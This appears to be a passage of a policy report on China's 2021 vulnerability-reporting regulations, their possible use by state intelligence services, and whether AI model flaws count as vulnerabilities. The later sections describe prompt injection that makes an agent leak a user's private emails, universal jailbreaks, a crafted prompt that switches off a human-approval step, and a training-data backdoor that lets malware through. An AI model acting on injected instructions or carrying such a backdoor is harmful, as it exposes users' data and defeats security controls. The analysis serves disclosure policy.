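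Later evidence suggests a decline but is thin. One unnamed foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that reports from China about its products had fallen significantly. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report by the US threat intelligence company Recorded Future with figures into 2025, describes a continuing decline in what Chinese universities, labs and firms disclose to affected companies, but gives no numbers for it. Some reporting continued. In August 2022, two years after the US listing and almost a year after the regulations took effect, a Qihoo researcher was still finding and disclosing flaws in VMware's products.

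One bug bounty platform paid Chinese researchers $4.2 million on behalf of US firms in 2021, about 10% of its payments that year. Extending the credit study to 2026 could show how much of this work continued after the regulations.

### What the public can read

Industrial control systems are the computers that run factories, power stations and water plants. The CNVD, the database of China's national computer emergency team, has a separate catalogue of flaws in them. Cary and Del Rosso found that the CNVD published a few hundred entries a year in this catalogue from 2018 to 2020 and ten in 2022. In an interview for The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary said the drop happened in the summer and autumn of 2021. The total number of entries published by the CNVD also fell significantly.

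The timing of this collapse fits the regulations far better than the timing of the drop at Microsoft does. How the regulations produced the collapse is less clear, and Cary and Del Rosso give two explanations that are hard to reconcile.

The paper's summary suggests that the CNVD now waits for a fix before it publishes, which would comply with Article 9's ban on earlier publication. But waiting should only delay entries, so the count would dip and then recover as manufacturers released their fixes, unless those fixes took more than a year.

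More worryingly, Cary and Del Rosso suggest that manufacturers aren't hearing about the flaws. MIIT has to pass its reports to the CNVD's operator. They reason that if MIIT also told the manufacturers, the manufacturers would release fixes and the CNVD would then list the flaws, but those entries are missing. The account of the foreign company that saw fewer reports from China partly supports this. The company was sending its own flaws to MIIT's industrial database and said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products.

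That argument holds only if the CNVD still lists every flaw once a fix exists, and it may not. MIIT's platform, the NVDB, has an unpublished database for industrial systems. Researchers may have switched to it, and the CNVD's staff may have stopped maintaining their own catalogue. Cary and Del Rosso themselves think that the compulsory reports undercut the older voluntary databases and that the agencies are fighting over jurisdiction.

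Manufacturers' own security notices could help explain the drop in CNVD entries. If manufacturers kept fixing flaws found by Chinese researchers at the old rate, the CNVD had stopped keeping its catalogue up to date. If those fixes also fell sharply, the reports probably weren't reaching manufacturers. Cary told The Record that the data suggest companies are not issuing patches. A count of CNVD entries can't establish that, though it does show that Chinese factory operators lost most of a public source of warnings.

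By contrast, the CNNVD, the Ministry of State Security's database, published a growing number of flaws. However, Cary and Del Rosso could match each of its entries to information that was already public elsewhere, so its growth doesn't mean that China discloses more. Readers also need an account to log in to the CNVD and CNNVD, according to Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising*. The NVDB is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

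Hacking contests have become more secretive too. According to Recorded Future, the Tianfu Cup did not take place publicly in 2024, and that year's Matrix Cup, with prizes worth $2.75 million, revealed little or nothing about the flaws its contestants found. The regulations bar contests from revealing unfixed flaws but don't require secrecy once a fix is out.

### The route from MIIT to the intelligence service

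The MSS isn't a named recipient of the compulsory reports, but Cary and Del Rosso traced how they could reach it anyway:

1. A provider reports a flaw to the NVDB. The online form asks how to trigger the flaw and lets the sender upload a proof of concept, according to Cary, who wouldn't tell The Record how he had obtained it.
2. The NVDB forwards the report to CNCERT/CC.
3. CNCERT/CC runs the CNVD, which distributes flaw data to "technology collaboration organisations". These are supposed to use the data in the security services they sell or provide.
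4. The organisations include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the bureau that runs the CNNVD. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the US insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works on "attack and defense".

Public documents support every step in this process. The regulations require MIIT to share reports with CNCERT/CC, the CNVD's charter provides for distribution to partners, and a public list names the partners. But the documents don't show what the partners receive. The CNVD might send them the full technical report on day 2, or it might send a short summary after the fix is out, which would be of little use to a hacker.

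Cary and Del Rosso write as though the partners can see what MIIT receives, but they say they cannot confirm that ordinary security companies can read all the reports in the NVDB. They raise this doubt while discussing defence, but it applies equally to attack.

They have no direct evidence of use either. They argue that organisations with ties to hacking "would be negligent" if they ignored such a resource. This is a fair guess about how intelligence services behave, but The Record went too far when it introduced the interview by saying the study "makes clear" that state hackers receive the reports and exploit them.

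Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso identified as members of the NVDB's databases, 48 also supply flaws to the CNNVD. These companies could also informally pass on what they learn in one system to the other, although the study documents only the shared membership.

The limited scope of compulsory reports weakens the worry about them, but gets little attention. Companies file them in China about flaws in their own products, whereas hackers who target American organisations need flaws in the products those organisations use. According to Recorded Future, Chinese groups have repeatedly attacked products made by Fortinet, VMware and Ivanti. A flaw in an Ivanti product would reach the NVDB only if Ivanti reported it in China, a Chinese company had the same faulty component in its own product, or someone who found it reported it voluntarily.

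Some foreign companies do report. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful on the member list of MIIT's industrial database. Cary told The Record that in the case they know best, the company's local branch made the decision. He also said he would be "astounded" if Microsoft took part without a workaround, such as giving as little detail as possible, but stressed that he had no inside knowledge.

MIIT also pays for some research into foreign products. In 2021 it started a pilot project on the security of internet-connected vehicles, with at least 61 research contracts. Researchers at one lab, which probably held six of these contracts, posted some of their attacks online, including attacks on foreign brands such as Tesla. The lab belongs to the expert group of MIIT's vehicle database. Cary and Del Rosso say telling the carmaker about the flaws was voluntary.

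The compulsory reports probably give the state its clearest view of flaws in Chinese-made products and in components that many companies share. That could still help hackers attack targets abroad, because people worldwide use Chinese routers and cameras. It would help them much less against the American corporate software involved in most of the published cases.

### What the MSS database receives directly

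The MSS has a more direct source of flaws, which doesn't depend on the 2021 regulations. Security companies can apply to become "technical support units" of the CNNVD. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, at least five of them critical. The two lower tiers have looser requirements. According to Recorded Future, contributors' rewards include money, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts.

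The CNNVD had 15 supporting companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the membership requirements and concluded that the companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These minimums assume that every company meets its membership terms, and the true figures could be much higher. Nobody has counted actual deliveries, and outsiders can't check them because the CNNVD doesn't credit its supporting companies for any entry.

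Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for use in attacks, as one would expect of an intelligence service. But the MSS is recruiting suppliers who join for business reasons, and this arrangement would work in much the same way if China repealed the regulations.

The usual evidence that the MSS misuses the CNNVD is older still. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017), a study for Recorded Future, compared 17,940 flaws that appeared in both the CNNVD and its US counterpart over two years. The CNNVD was normally faster, listing flaws an average of 13 days after public disclosure, compared with 33 for the US database. The study looked at 268 exceptions, which the US database listed within six days and the CNNVD took more than 28 days to list.

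Of these delayed flaws, 43% were of high severity, compared with about a third of all flaws. The study gives a 0.016% probability that such a difference would arise by chance. But the US database lists serious flaws faster than minor ones, as Moriuchi and Ladd point out, so any group of flaws chosen for quick American listing will contain more serious flaws than average. Some of the difference would therefore exist even if the MSS had never interfered with the Chinese database.

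Another comparison is weaker than it looks. Of 32 flaws exploited by Chinese hacking groups' malware, the US database listed 31 before the CNNVD did. The CNNVD was first for 43% of all flaws, so it would be expected to be first for about 13 or 14 of these. But Moriuchi and Ladd ran the same test on 13 flaws exploited by malware from a group associated with the US National Security Agency, and the US database was first for 11. With samples this small, the difference between 31 of 32 and 11 of 13 could easily be chance. The simplest explanation for both results is that the US database lists important flaws quickly.

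The better evidence comes from flaws that a company announced on the same day. In one batch from Microsoft, the CNNVD listed two low-severity flaws after 36 days and four flaws of higher severity after 57. In a batch from the network equipment maker Cisco, it listed the minor flaws after 42 days and the others after 148. Ordinary delays don't easily explain why the more serious flaws took longer, and the CNNVD's entries for serious flaws didn't contain extra analysis that might account for the added time.

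All the flaws in the study were already public when the measured delays began. Microsoft announced and fixed one of the delayed flaws, in its Office software, on 11 April 2017. The CNNVD listed it on 7 June, and between those dates a suspected Chinese group used it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The late listing is unlikely to have kept those analysts from hearing about the flaw, though it could have left Chinese readers unaware of it. The motive is easier to see in the longest delay, 236 days, which concerned software that secretly sent users' text messages and contacts from phones, most of them in China, to a server in China.

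Recorded Future's 2018 follow-up, *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, reported that the CNNVD, the MSS database, had changed the original publication dates of the delayed flaws. iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them* puts the number at 267 or more. The changes strengthened the case of the database's critics. Embarrassed officials might have made them to hide ordinary slowness, but the changes still show that someone was willing to falsify a public safety record.

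Cary and Del Rosso cite this study as evidence that the MSS withheld flaws submitted to its database so that hackers could use them. The delays make it plausible that the MSS reviewed flaws for their intelligence value, but they don't show that it used unpublished reports, because the study contains none.

### Zero-days in the wild

Counting attacks is another way to test the worry that officials pass unfixed flaws to hackers. If officials do, Chinese groups should use more zero-days than they otherwise would.

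Microsoft (2022) wrote in its annual report on digital threats that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the past year, and that the increase "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. It said the rules "might enable" parts of the government to stockpile flaws. Microsoft sees a great deal of hacking, so its impression that Chinese use had risen deserves some weight. But it also said that companies must report a flaw for government review before sharing it with the product's owner, which the regulations don't require.

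Microsoft offered five examples:

- **SolarWinds Serv-U.** The attacks came to light in July 2021, before the regulations took effect.
- **Zoho, first flaw.** The flaw became public on 6 September 2021, five days after the regulations took effect, and the attacks that Microsoft describes came later that month.
- **Zoho, second flaw.** A Chinese group was using this one in late October 2021.
- **Microsoft Exchange.** A contestant revealed this flaw at the Tianfu Cup in mid-October 2021, and attackers were using it within days.
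- **Atlassian Confluence.** A Chinese group probably had working attack code four days before the flaw became public in June 2022.

None of these five cases can be traced to a report under the regulations. The SolarWinds case happened before the rules took effect, and the Exchange case involves a contest. In the other three, the flaws could have leaked from the NVDB, but hackers could equally have found or bought them. Microsoft also gave no count of Chinese zero-days to support the rise it claimed. Its worldwide chart shows 41 zero-days in the year to June 2022, down from 44 the year before. Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, said nobody had yet found solid evidence for the theory.

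The contests have a better-documented link to hacking than the compulsory reports do. Cary told The Record that in an earlier case, uncovered by MIT Technology Review, the government picked up a flaw from the Tianfu Cup within a day and used it against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

The rise did not continue in later years. Recorded Future counts twelve zero-days that Chinese groups used in 2023 and five in 2024. In its figures for part of 2025, Chinese groups accounted for ten of 104 worldwide. The company thinks the decline since 2023 may be a sign that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis.

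Microsoft treated a rise in zero-day use as evidence that the regulations feed a stockpile, while Recorded Future treats a fall as consistent with one. Recorded Future might be right, but if both outcomes fit the theory, annual counts are weak evidence for or against it. The counts are also small and incomplete, because a zero-day is included only if someone notices it and works out who used it. Recorded Future acknowledges this and adds that many organisations are slow to install fixes, so Chinese groups can often get in through old flaws and have less need for new ones.

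To make a convincing case, investigators would need to find a flaw that a provider had reported to the NVDB and show that hackers started using it between the report and the fix, preferably with traces of the provider's own proof of concept in their tools. No published case meets that standard, though the evidence would be hard to get even if such leaks were common.

### The defensive case

The Chinese government presented the regulations as a way to strengthen cyber defences, according to Bitdefender's *China might be hoarding and deploying undisclosed vulnerabilities, Microsoft says*. When Microsoft accused China of abusing the rules, the Foreign Ministry did not respond to questions, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

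Cary and Del Rosso make a stronger case for the system's defensive value than any official they quote. An American security company learns of a new flaw when somebody publishes it or when attackers use it against one of the company's customers. If Chinese security companies can read every report in the NVDB, they can program their products to recognise an attack before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso write that this would give China "significant defensive advantages" over the American system. MIIT's database for mobile apps also has a team that helps companies repair their software, which is useful because many Chinese companies have poor security.

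Still, Cary and Del Rosso doubt that defence is the main purpose. They cite data from the security company Mandiant showing that in 2018 and 2019 companies took about nine days to fix a flaw after someone reported it, which is too little time for a government to do much good with early notice. But the resulting window of a week is also short for hackers. In the interview with The Record, Cary answers that a steady supply of flaws matters more to attackers than how long any one flaw stays usable, since a team that needs to break into a company today can look through the newest ones. He and Del Rosso also concede that nobody knows how long Chinese companies take to fix flaws.

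Pooling reports also puts China at risk, because a database of unfixed flaws in Chinese products is an excellent target for foreign spies. Cary and Del Rosso give this as a reason for the United States not to build such a database.

### How the United States decides

The US government keeps some flaws secret too. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, it reviews serious flaws its agencies have found and decides case by case whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. It published the process's charter in 2017. Scott and colleagues note that Britain, Canada and Australia have also made parts of their procedures public.

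Individual decisions in the US process are secret, and the process has gaps. Scott and colleagues point out that public documents don't explain well what happens to flaws the government learns about when companies share threat information with it. Such sharing is the closest American parallel to a report in the NVDB. Recorded Future says the process generally favours disclosure, but outsiders have to take much of that on trust.

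The main difference between the two countries is that China requires companies to report flaws to the government. Agencies in both countries find flaws themselves or buy them, but the United States has no general rule that makes a company hand over an unfixed flaw in its own product. In The Record, Cary compared the Chinese system to a hypothetical law requiring US companies to report every flaw to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, with the CIA and the NSA as partners on the database.

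Another difference is that the American charter requires officials to weigh the benefits of secrecy against the risk to users, while China's 2021 regulations do not. China's Cybersecurity Law allows officials to use the information only for protective purposes. On paper this is stricter than the American rule, but outsiders can't see how officials apply it because there is no published procedure.

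Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, reviews another Atlantic Council study, which argues that the United States is falling behind. American agencies buy a few very reliable and expensive exploits through large contractors, while China draws on universities, contests and many small firms. Uren finds the study's account of the American pipeline excellent and its account of the Chinese one less so, because it describes "what Americans think about China's pipeline". The same caution applies to most of the research on the 2021 regulations. Cary and Del Rosso worked from Chinese documents, which helps, but Chinese officials and engineers who know how the reports are passed on have not described the process publicly.

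### Flaws in bulk

The studies that measured the system all date from a time when people found most flaws one at a time. AI tools are now changing this, in China as elsewhere. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* reported that Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, claimed to have found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws with an AI agent. They included ones in Microsoft Office and in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that some came from the Tianfu Cup. Anthropic says its Mythos model, which both headlines mention, has found thousands of flaws.

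At a conference in Beijing in 2026, Zhou said a newer tool had found 3,432 flaws. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* reports that the government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. The rest may be false alarms, duplicates or real flaws that nobody has checked yet, so the total is weak evidence of what the tool can do. Zhou has a product to sell, although he also admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones. "We cannot afford to wait", he said, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*.

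The regulations don't require 360 to tell the government about flaws it finds in other companies' products, yet some part of the government evidently looked at the 105 confirmed flaws. It is unclear from the coverage which agency did so, or whether the makers had been told by then. Before July 2020, 360 was Microsoft's most productive Chinese source of bug reports. If it now finds Office flaws by machine and reports them to the government first, that would be a much larger change than any in the credit data, but so far nobody has shown where those flaws were reported.

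Bulk discovery can also make the compulsory reports more valuable to the state without any change in the law. The number of unfixed flaws in the NVDB at any time is roughly the number of reports per day multiplied by the average exposure window in days. If providers filed 10 reports a day and the average window were 30 days, the state would hold about 300 unfixed flaws. If AI tools raised the rate to 100 a day, it would hold about 3,000. If the extra work also slowed repairs so that the window doubled, it would hold about 6,000.

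Officials would struggle to use so many reports, for defence or attack. Even in 2022 Scott and colleagues doubted that MIIT could cope with the volume the regulations seemed to demand. The ministry had anticipated some of this. In 2019 a research institute that now helps to oversee the platform hired a contractor to build a system that automatically validates flaws and scores their severity, according to Cary and Del Rosso. Such a tool would be as useful to a hacking team as to officials deciding which hospital to warn first.

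A provider that receives 200 machine-written reports in a week must check each report immediately and send the real vulnerabilities to MIIT within two days, while the same engineers also have to write the fixes. It may be tempted to forward everything unchecked, which would fill the NVDB with invalid reports, or to report only what looks serious, which the regulations don't allow.

AI could also make the reports less valuable to hackers. A team with a good AI tool can search for flaws in the product it wants to attack without relying on a provider to report one. Recorded Future expects Chinese contractors to enlarge the state's stock of usable flaws in this way. If that happens, the compulsory reports will matter less as a source of new flaws and more as a guide to which flaws in that stock a provider has found and is about to fix.

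## Whether an AI model flaw counts as a vulnerability

The two-day reporting duty applies to a flaw in an AI model only if the model is a "network product" (网络产品) and the flaw is a "security vulnerability" (安全漏洞). The 2021 regulations define neither term. The limits on publishing flaws and sharing them abroad depend on the same two conditions.

An AI model flaw can be any weakness in a model's behaviour, or in its weights (the numbers it learns in training), that lets people misuse it, manipulate it or make it fail. Some of these weaknesses are ordinary software vulnerabilities, but many are not. MIIT would probably decide the doubtful cases. According to Duan and Xie, it has general charge of managing vulnerabilities, while the Cyberspace Administration coordinates the system and the police pursue people who exploit vulnerabilities. None of the three appears to have ruled on whether a model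 is a network product or whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, so any answer is an interpretation of the regulations.

### Whether a model is a network product

The Cybersecurity Law defines a network and a network operator, but not a network product. Article 2 of the regulations adds only that hardware and software both count. The national standard on managing vulnerabilities, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2020), took effect three months before the regulations. It defines a provider of network products and services as a person or organisation that provides them, which does little to clarify what a network product is.

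An AI model that anyone can download is probably software in the sense of Article 2. A trained model is mainly a huge file of numbers that determine most of what the product does, and developers release models much as they release software, with version numbers and licences. But the file does nothing until another program loads it, so a developer contesting a fine could argue that the model is data, like the map file in a navigation app, and that only the program around it is software.

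The answer also depends on how people get the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model and runs an online chatbot. The weights look like a product, but the chatbot's website looks like a service, and the provider's duties don't cover services. A phone app or a car with a voice assistant is plainly a product, and a model inside it is a component that may come from another supplier. If a weakness is in the published weights as well as the chatbot, the product rules still apply to DeepSeek even if most people use the website.

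### What Chinese law means by a vulnerability

The management standard defines "vulnerability" by reference to a general glossary and a companion standard on identifying and describing vulnerabilities. These are GB/T standards, which are voluntary, so their definitions can guide but not bind MIIT's interpretation of the regulations.

In everyday technical Chinese, 漏洞 means much the same as "vulnerability" in English. The cloud provider CTyun, in a glossary for its customers, defines it as a defect in hardware, software, the implementation of a protocol or a system's security policy that can let an attacker access or damage a system without authorisation. A password check that anyone can skip clearly fits this definition, but a jailbreak fits it badly because the person using it often has a valid account. The system keeps running, nobody else's data leaks, and the user only gets text that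 the developer didn't want the model to write.

Two parts of the Cybersecurity Law support a wider reading. Its definition of cybersecurity includes preventing the unlawful use of networks, and someone who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot could be using a network unlawfully. Article 24 also covers both products and services, and requires providers to act on security defects and other risks as well as vulnerabilities. A developer might therefore have to remedy and report a jailbreak that isn't a vulnerability (漏洞). But the 2021 regulations set a recipient and deadline only for reporting vulnerabilities in products, so it is unclear whom the developer must tell about anything else, or how soon.

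The procedure in the management standard also fits code better than model behaviour. The provider verifies the flaw, gives users a patch, an upgrade or temporary advice, and checks whether its other products have the same problem. The procedure ends if no provider, operator or vulnerability database can verify the flaw. Software bugs can be hard to reproduce too, but chatbots usually vary their answers by design. A prompt that gets past a model's training three times in ten could easily fail when an engineer tries it once, so somebody would have to decide how many attempts count as verification.

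### The argument over CVE numbers

Security specialists outside China have been arguing about the same boundary in deciding which AI model flaws should get CVE numbers. The CVE Program keeps a worldwide list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and numbers each one so that different organisations can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Several hundred organisations can assign the numbers, and many are software makers covering their own products. The program's rules don't bind MIIT, but they define what counts as a vulnerability in far more detail than the 2021 regulations do.

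NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile prompt is turning inputs into outputs according to its weights, as it always does. It compares the model to the database behind a badly written website, which works as designed even when the website passes it an attacker's commands. NVIDIA thinks the application around a model, like the website, should control who can query it and catch malicious requests.

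NVIDIA proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number:

- The model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property.
- The problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it.

The paper argues that almost no AI model flaw counts as a vulnerability, because any model that people can query freely can be manipulated and can leak traces of its training data. Giving such a flaw a vulnerability number would only restate that fact. The paper makes an exception for backdoors that someone has deliberately planted through training data, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

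NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them off a list of vulnerable products. But it also makes frameworks that would receive vulnerability numbers instead, so its position isn't purely self-serving.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability more broadly than NVIDIA does. NVIDIA describes one as a weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that data stays secret and unaltered and that the system keeps working. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also include "conditions or behaviors" that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A model's behaviour can meet that description without any defective code. Under the rules, assigners may not decide whether to give a flaw a CVE number based on the type of technology alone, and artificial intelligence is listed as an example.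 A flaw can get a number even if no fix exists, and an assigner who still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign one.

However, the same rules contain a strong argument for leaving out jailbreaks. Under rule 4.1.6, the ability to get around "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques should not normally count as a vulnerability. Antivirus software is an example, since it is known to miss some malware. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks similar. The rule makes an exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", and a prompt that defeats a model's refusals on nearly every topic might be evidence that the exception applies.

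NVIDIA's argument is most convincing when the application's developer can fix the problem, for example by limiting what the model is allowed to do, and less convincing when only the model's developer can fix it. A small company that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model can add a filter, but it usually can't retrain the model. Even if all models can be jailbroken, a particular jailbreak can work on one version and fail on the next, and users of the older version could act on that information.

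Organisations treat jailbreaks differently. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks, which it asks people to report through separate channels. But if a flaw is public and the supplier has announced that it won't assign a number, a body higher up in the CVE Program has to decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that coordinates reports, publishes notes on jailbreaks in the same catalogue as its notes on hard disk drivers, and calls these jailbreaks vulnerabilities. The notes have their own numbering and don't entitle a flaw to a CVE number.

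Minutes of the CVE Board (2024) record one member's worry that outsiders would decide which AI flaws the CVE programme covers if the programme didn't do so soon. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that its AI working group was still drafting a position. By that October, the group had a draft playbook on prompt injection and on model files that run hidden code when a program loads them. It told the Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view, and both positions allow for some flaws in models, though NVIDIA allows for just one.

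Other organisations have put off a decision or want a wider scope. The AI Vulnerability Database, a project of an American non-profit, added 277 entries in a recent release but files all new submissions as "reports". Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that this is because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, also leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from software flaws. It found that vendors clarified their rules on AI flaws later than academic work and real incidents warranted.

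AI flaws already appear on the CVE list, though in small numbers. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025, and classed about 2,000 of them (1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were conventional bugs in software for building and running AI. The remaining third, about 670 entries, involved attacks on AI systems themselves. The list therefore doesn't ignore such attacks, but the totals don't separate flaws in models from flaws in applications, which is the distinction NVIDIA and its critics disagree about. The totals also depend on how accurately the agents sorted the entries.

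### Six test cases

The table shows how the same tests apply to six kinds of flaw. Every entry in the last column is an interpretation of the 2021 text, based on the assumption that the company responsible is in China.

| Flaw | Defect | Provider | Fix | Breach of security | Covered by the 2021 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inference server runs an attacker's code | Yes, in the code | Yes | Corrected version | Yes | Almost certainly |
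| An AI company leaves a database open | Yes, in the configuration | Only an operator | Close the access | Yes | Very probably the duty to repair, but not the two-day report |
| Prompt injection makes an agent leak data | Usually, in what the agent may do | The agent's supplier, perhaps also the model's developer | Often partial | Yes | Probably, if the agent is a product |
| A universal jailbreak | Disputed | Yes, often several | Partial | Disputed | Probably not, with low confidence |
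| A backdoor planted through training data | Yes, in the weights | Whoever releases the model | Clean weights | Yes, if the trigger does harm | Probably, if the model is a product |
| A dangerous capability found in testing | No | Yes | None in the usual sense | No | Almost certainly not |

In February 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, which is a program that loads a model and answers users' requests. The flaw let attackers run their own code on the server without logging in, and the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. This is an ordinary vulnerability in the software that runs a model, and NVIDIA would agree that it deserves a CVE number.

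The only real uncertainty, as with Alibaba and Log4j, is whether a company is a provider or an operator. A company that sells machines with vLLM installed is a provider, while one that runs vLLM only on its own servers is an operator.

Some attacks that seem to exploit a flaw in a model exploit a software flaw instead. If an attacker hides code in a model file and a program runs it when loading the file, the weakness is in the file format or the loader. NVIDIA notes that converting the model to a safer format removes the risk without changing the model's behaviour.

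In January 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the cloud security company Wiz examined which of DeepSeek's systems were visible from the internet. It found about 30 subdomains. Most were harmless, but two led to a database that required no password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz found the database "within minutes" of starting.

Anyone with a browser could run commands on DeepSeek's database. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Depending on how DeepSeek had set up the database, an attacker might also have been able to copy files from the server. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. It told DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access.

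The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an automatically generated entry in a public monitor, classes the breach as an AI incident because the data came from an AI system. The security flaw was an open database, a mistake any business could make, and had nothing to do with AI. Under OpenAI's policy, it would not get a CVE number because misconfigurations are excluded.

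Under the 2021 regulations, DeepSeek was an operator with a flaw in its own system, so it had to repair the flaw, which it apparently did, but did not have to report it to MIIT. A leak of user data could create separate duties under other Chinese rules. The regulations would matter more to someone in China who found such a flaw than they did to Wiz, which was outside the country. Wiz's blog post names the exposed hosts and ports. A researcher in Shanghai who published the same post might have broken the ban on publishing details of flaws in systems that operators are using, even though DeepSeek had already fixed the flaw.

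### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The danger is greatest with agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending messages or running code. For example, if someone asks an agent to summarise her inbox, instructions in a stranger's email could make the agent forward private messages to an outside address.

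That is a breach of confidentiality by any definition. The defect is usually in what the agent is allowed to do without asking, and its supplier can often fix that with ordinary code. A CVE entry from August 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes a flaw in a set of Amazon tools for agents. The tools were supposed to ask a person before running code, but a crafted prompt could disable that step. The entry lists a corrected version, as it would for any other bug.

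The model still tends to obey strangers after such a fix. The security company Expel notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has layers of protection outside the model for this reason. A flaw is easy to classify as a vulnerability if an attacker exploits a missing permission check. If the attacker instead gets past a filter meant to recognise malicious text, rule 4.1.6 suggests that the flaw isn't a vulnerability in CVE terms, even though the same private messages are exposed.

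The 2021 regulations contain no rule like 4.1.6, so a Chinese supplier whose agent leaked data would have trouble arguing that the flaw was outside Article 7. It is less clear whether the model's developer must also report the flaw. If the model counts as a faulty component, the agent's supplier must notify the developer, who then has to report too, but the developer has no such duty if the fault is only in the agent's permissions.

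A universal jailbreak works on most of the requests a model should refuse, and some work on many models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that could make several AI services produce dangerous or illegal content. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that AI flaws often affect several companies, which the existing disclosure system has trouble coordinating. CVE numbers also suit these cases poorly. Products that share a piece of faulty code share one number, but unrelated models share no code, so a prompt that worked on ten of them could need ten numbers.

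When a prompt gets past the refusals of several models, each developer can train against the prompt or filter it, but a reworded version may still work. If a model's weights are public, people can also keep using old copies. A flaw can be a vulnerability even if it has no fix, since Article 7 covers unfixed flaws above all. Whether defeating a refusal breaches security is harder to decide. It sounds like a breach because the developer built the refusal deliberately as a protection, but the refusal protected the developer's content policy, and the attacker gained no access to anyone's system or data.

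The ordinary meaning of 漏洞 ("vulnerability") therefore suggests that the regulations don't cover jailbreaks, while the Cybersecurity Law's reference to unlawful use weakly suggests that they do. The first reading seems better, but MIIT could still adopt the second without amending the regulations. The submissions that CAIVD, its specialised database for AI products, accepts in practice may be a better guide than the wording. The answer also changes if the jailbreak gives access to something. If a jailbroken customer service bot reveals another customer's address, the flaw seems similar to the leaking agent's and should be classified the same way.

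### Backdoors and dangerous capabilities

An attacker who can slip examples into a model's training data may be able to teach it a hidden response. For instance, a model that checks software for malware could be taught to pass any file that contains a certain phrase. It would behave normally when tested on files without the phrase, so the developer might release it without noticing the flaw.

The best candidate for a vulnerability inside a model is a backdoor. It is a definite defect in a specific file, and people who use other models don't have it. NVIDIA makes its exception for this case, although it thinks that checking where data and models come from would often handle it better. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (January 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, goes further. It argues that backdoored models and poisoned datasets fall outside the CVE Program's traditional scope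 and that the programme should expand to include them. The current CVE Program rules allow, but don't require, an assigner to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. A poisoned dataset that nobody has trained on yet is harder to count as a vulnerability, because the harm appears only in models trained on it.

If a Chinese company released the malware checker as a download, the 2021 regulations would probably apply. The company would be the provider even if the poisoned data came from somebody else, and the backdoor would let attackers past a security control, which is close to the ordinary meaning of 漏洞. The main remaining doubt is whether weights are software. Repair may be slow, because the company has to find and remove the poisoned examples, retrain the model and then persuade people to replace their copies. Companies that have built their own versions on the backdoored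 weights would have to do the same, and each is arguably a provider that must make its own report.

A dangerous capability is a different sort of problem, because it can exist without any malfunction or break-in. For example, a developer testing a new model before release might find that it can give a novice real help in making a pathogen. The developer can withhold the model, restrict who uses it or try to remove the knowledge, but a security engineer would not call any of these a patch. The CVE rules exclude general-purpose malicious code from the definition of a vulnerability, because a tool for attacking others isn't a weakness in itself. They also advise against assigning CVE numbers for products that were never publicly available.

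The 2021 text has the same gap, and it is hard to see how MIIT could close it through interpretation. The regulations would not require a Chinese developer that found this capability to tell the ministry, although a government might well consider it more urgent than any router bug. They also would not stop the developer from describing the result to a foreign laboratory, though other laws on secrets or exports might.

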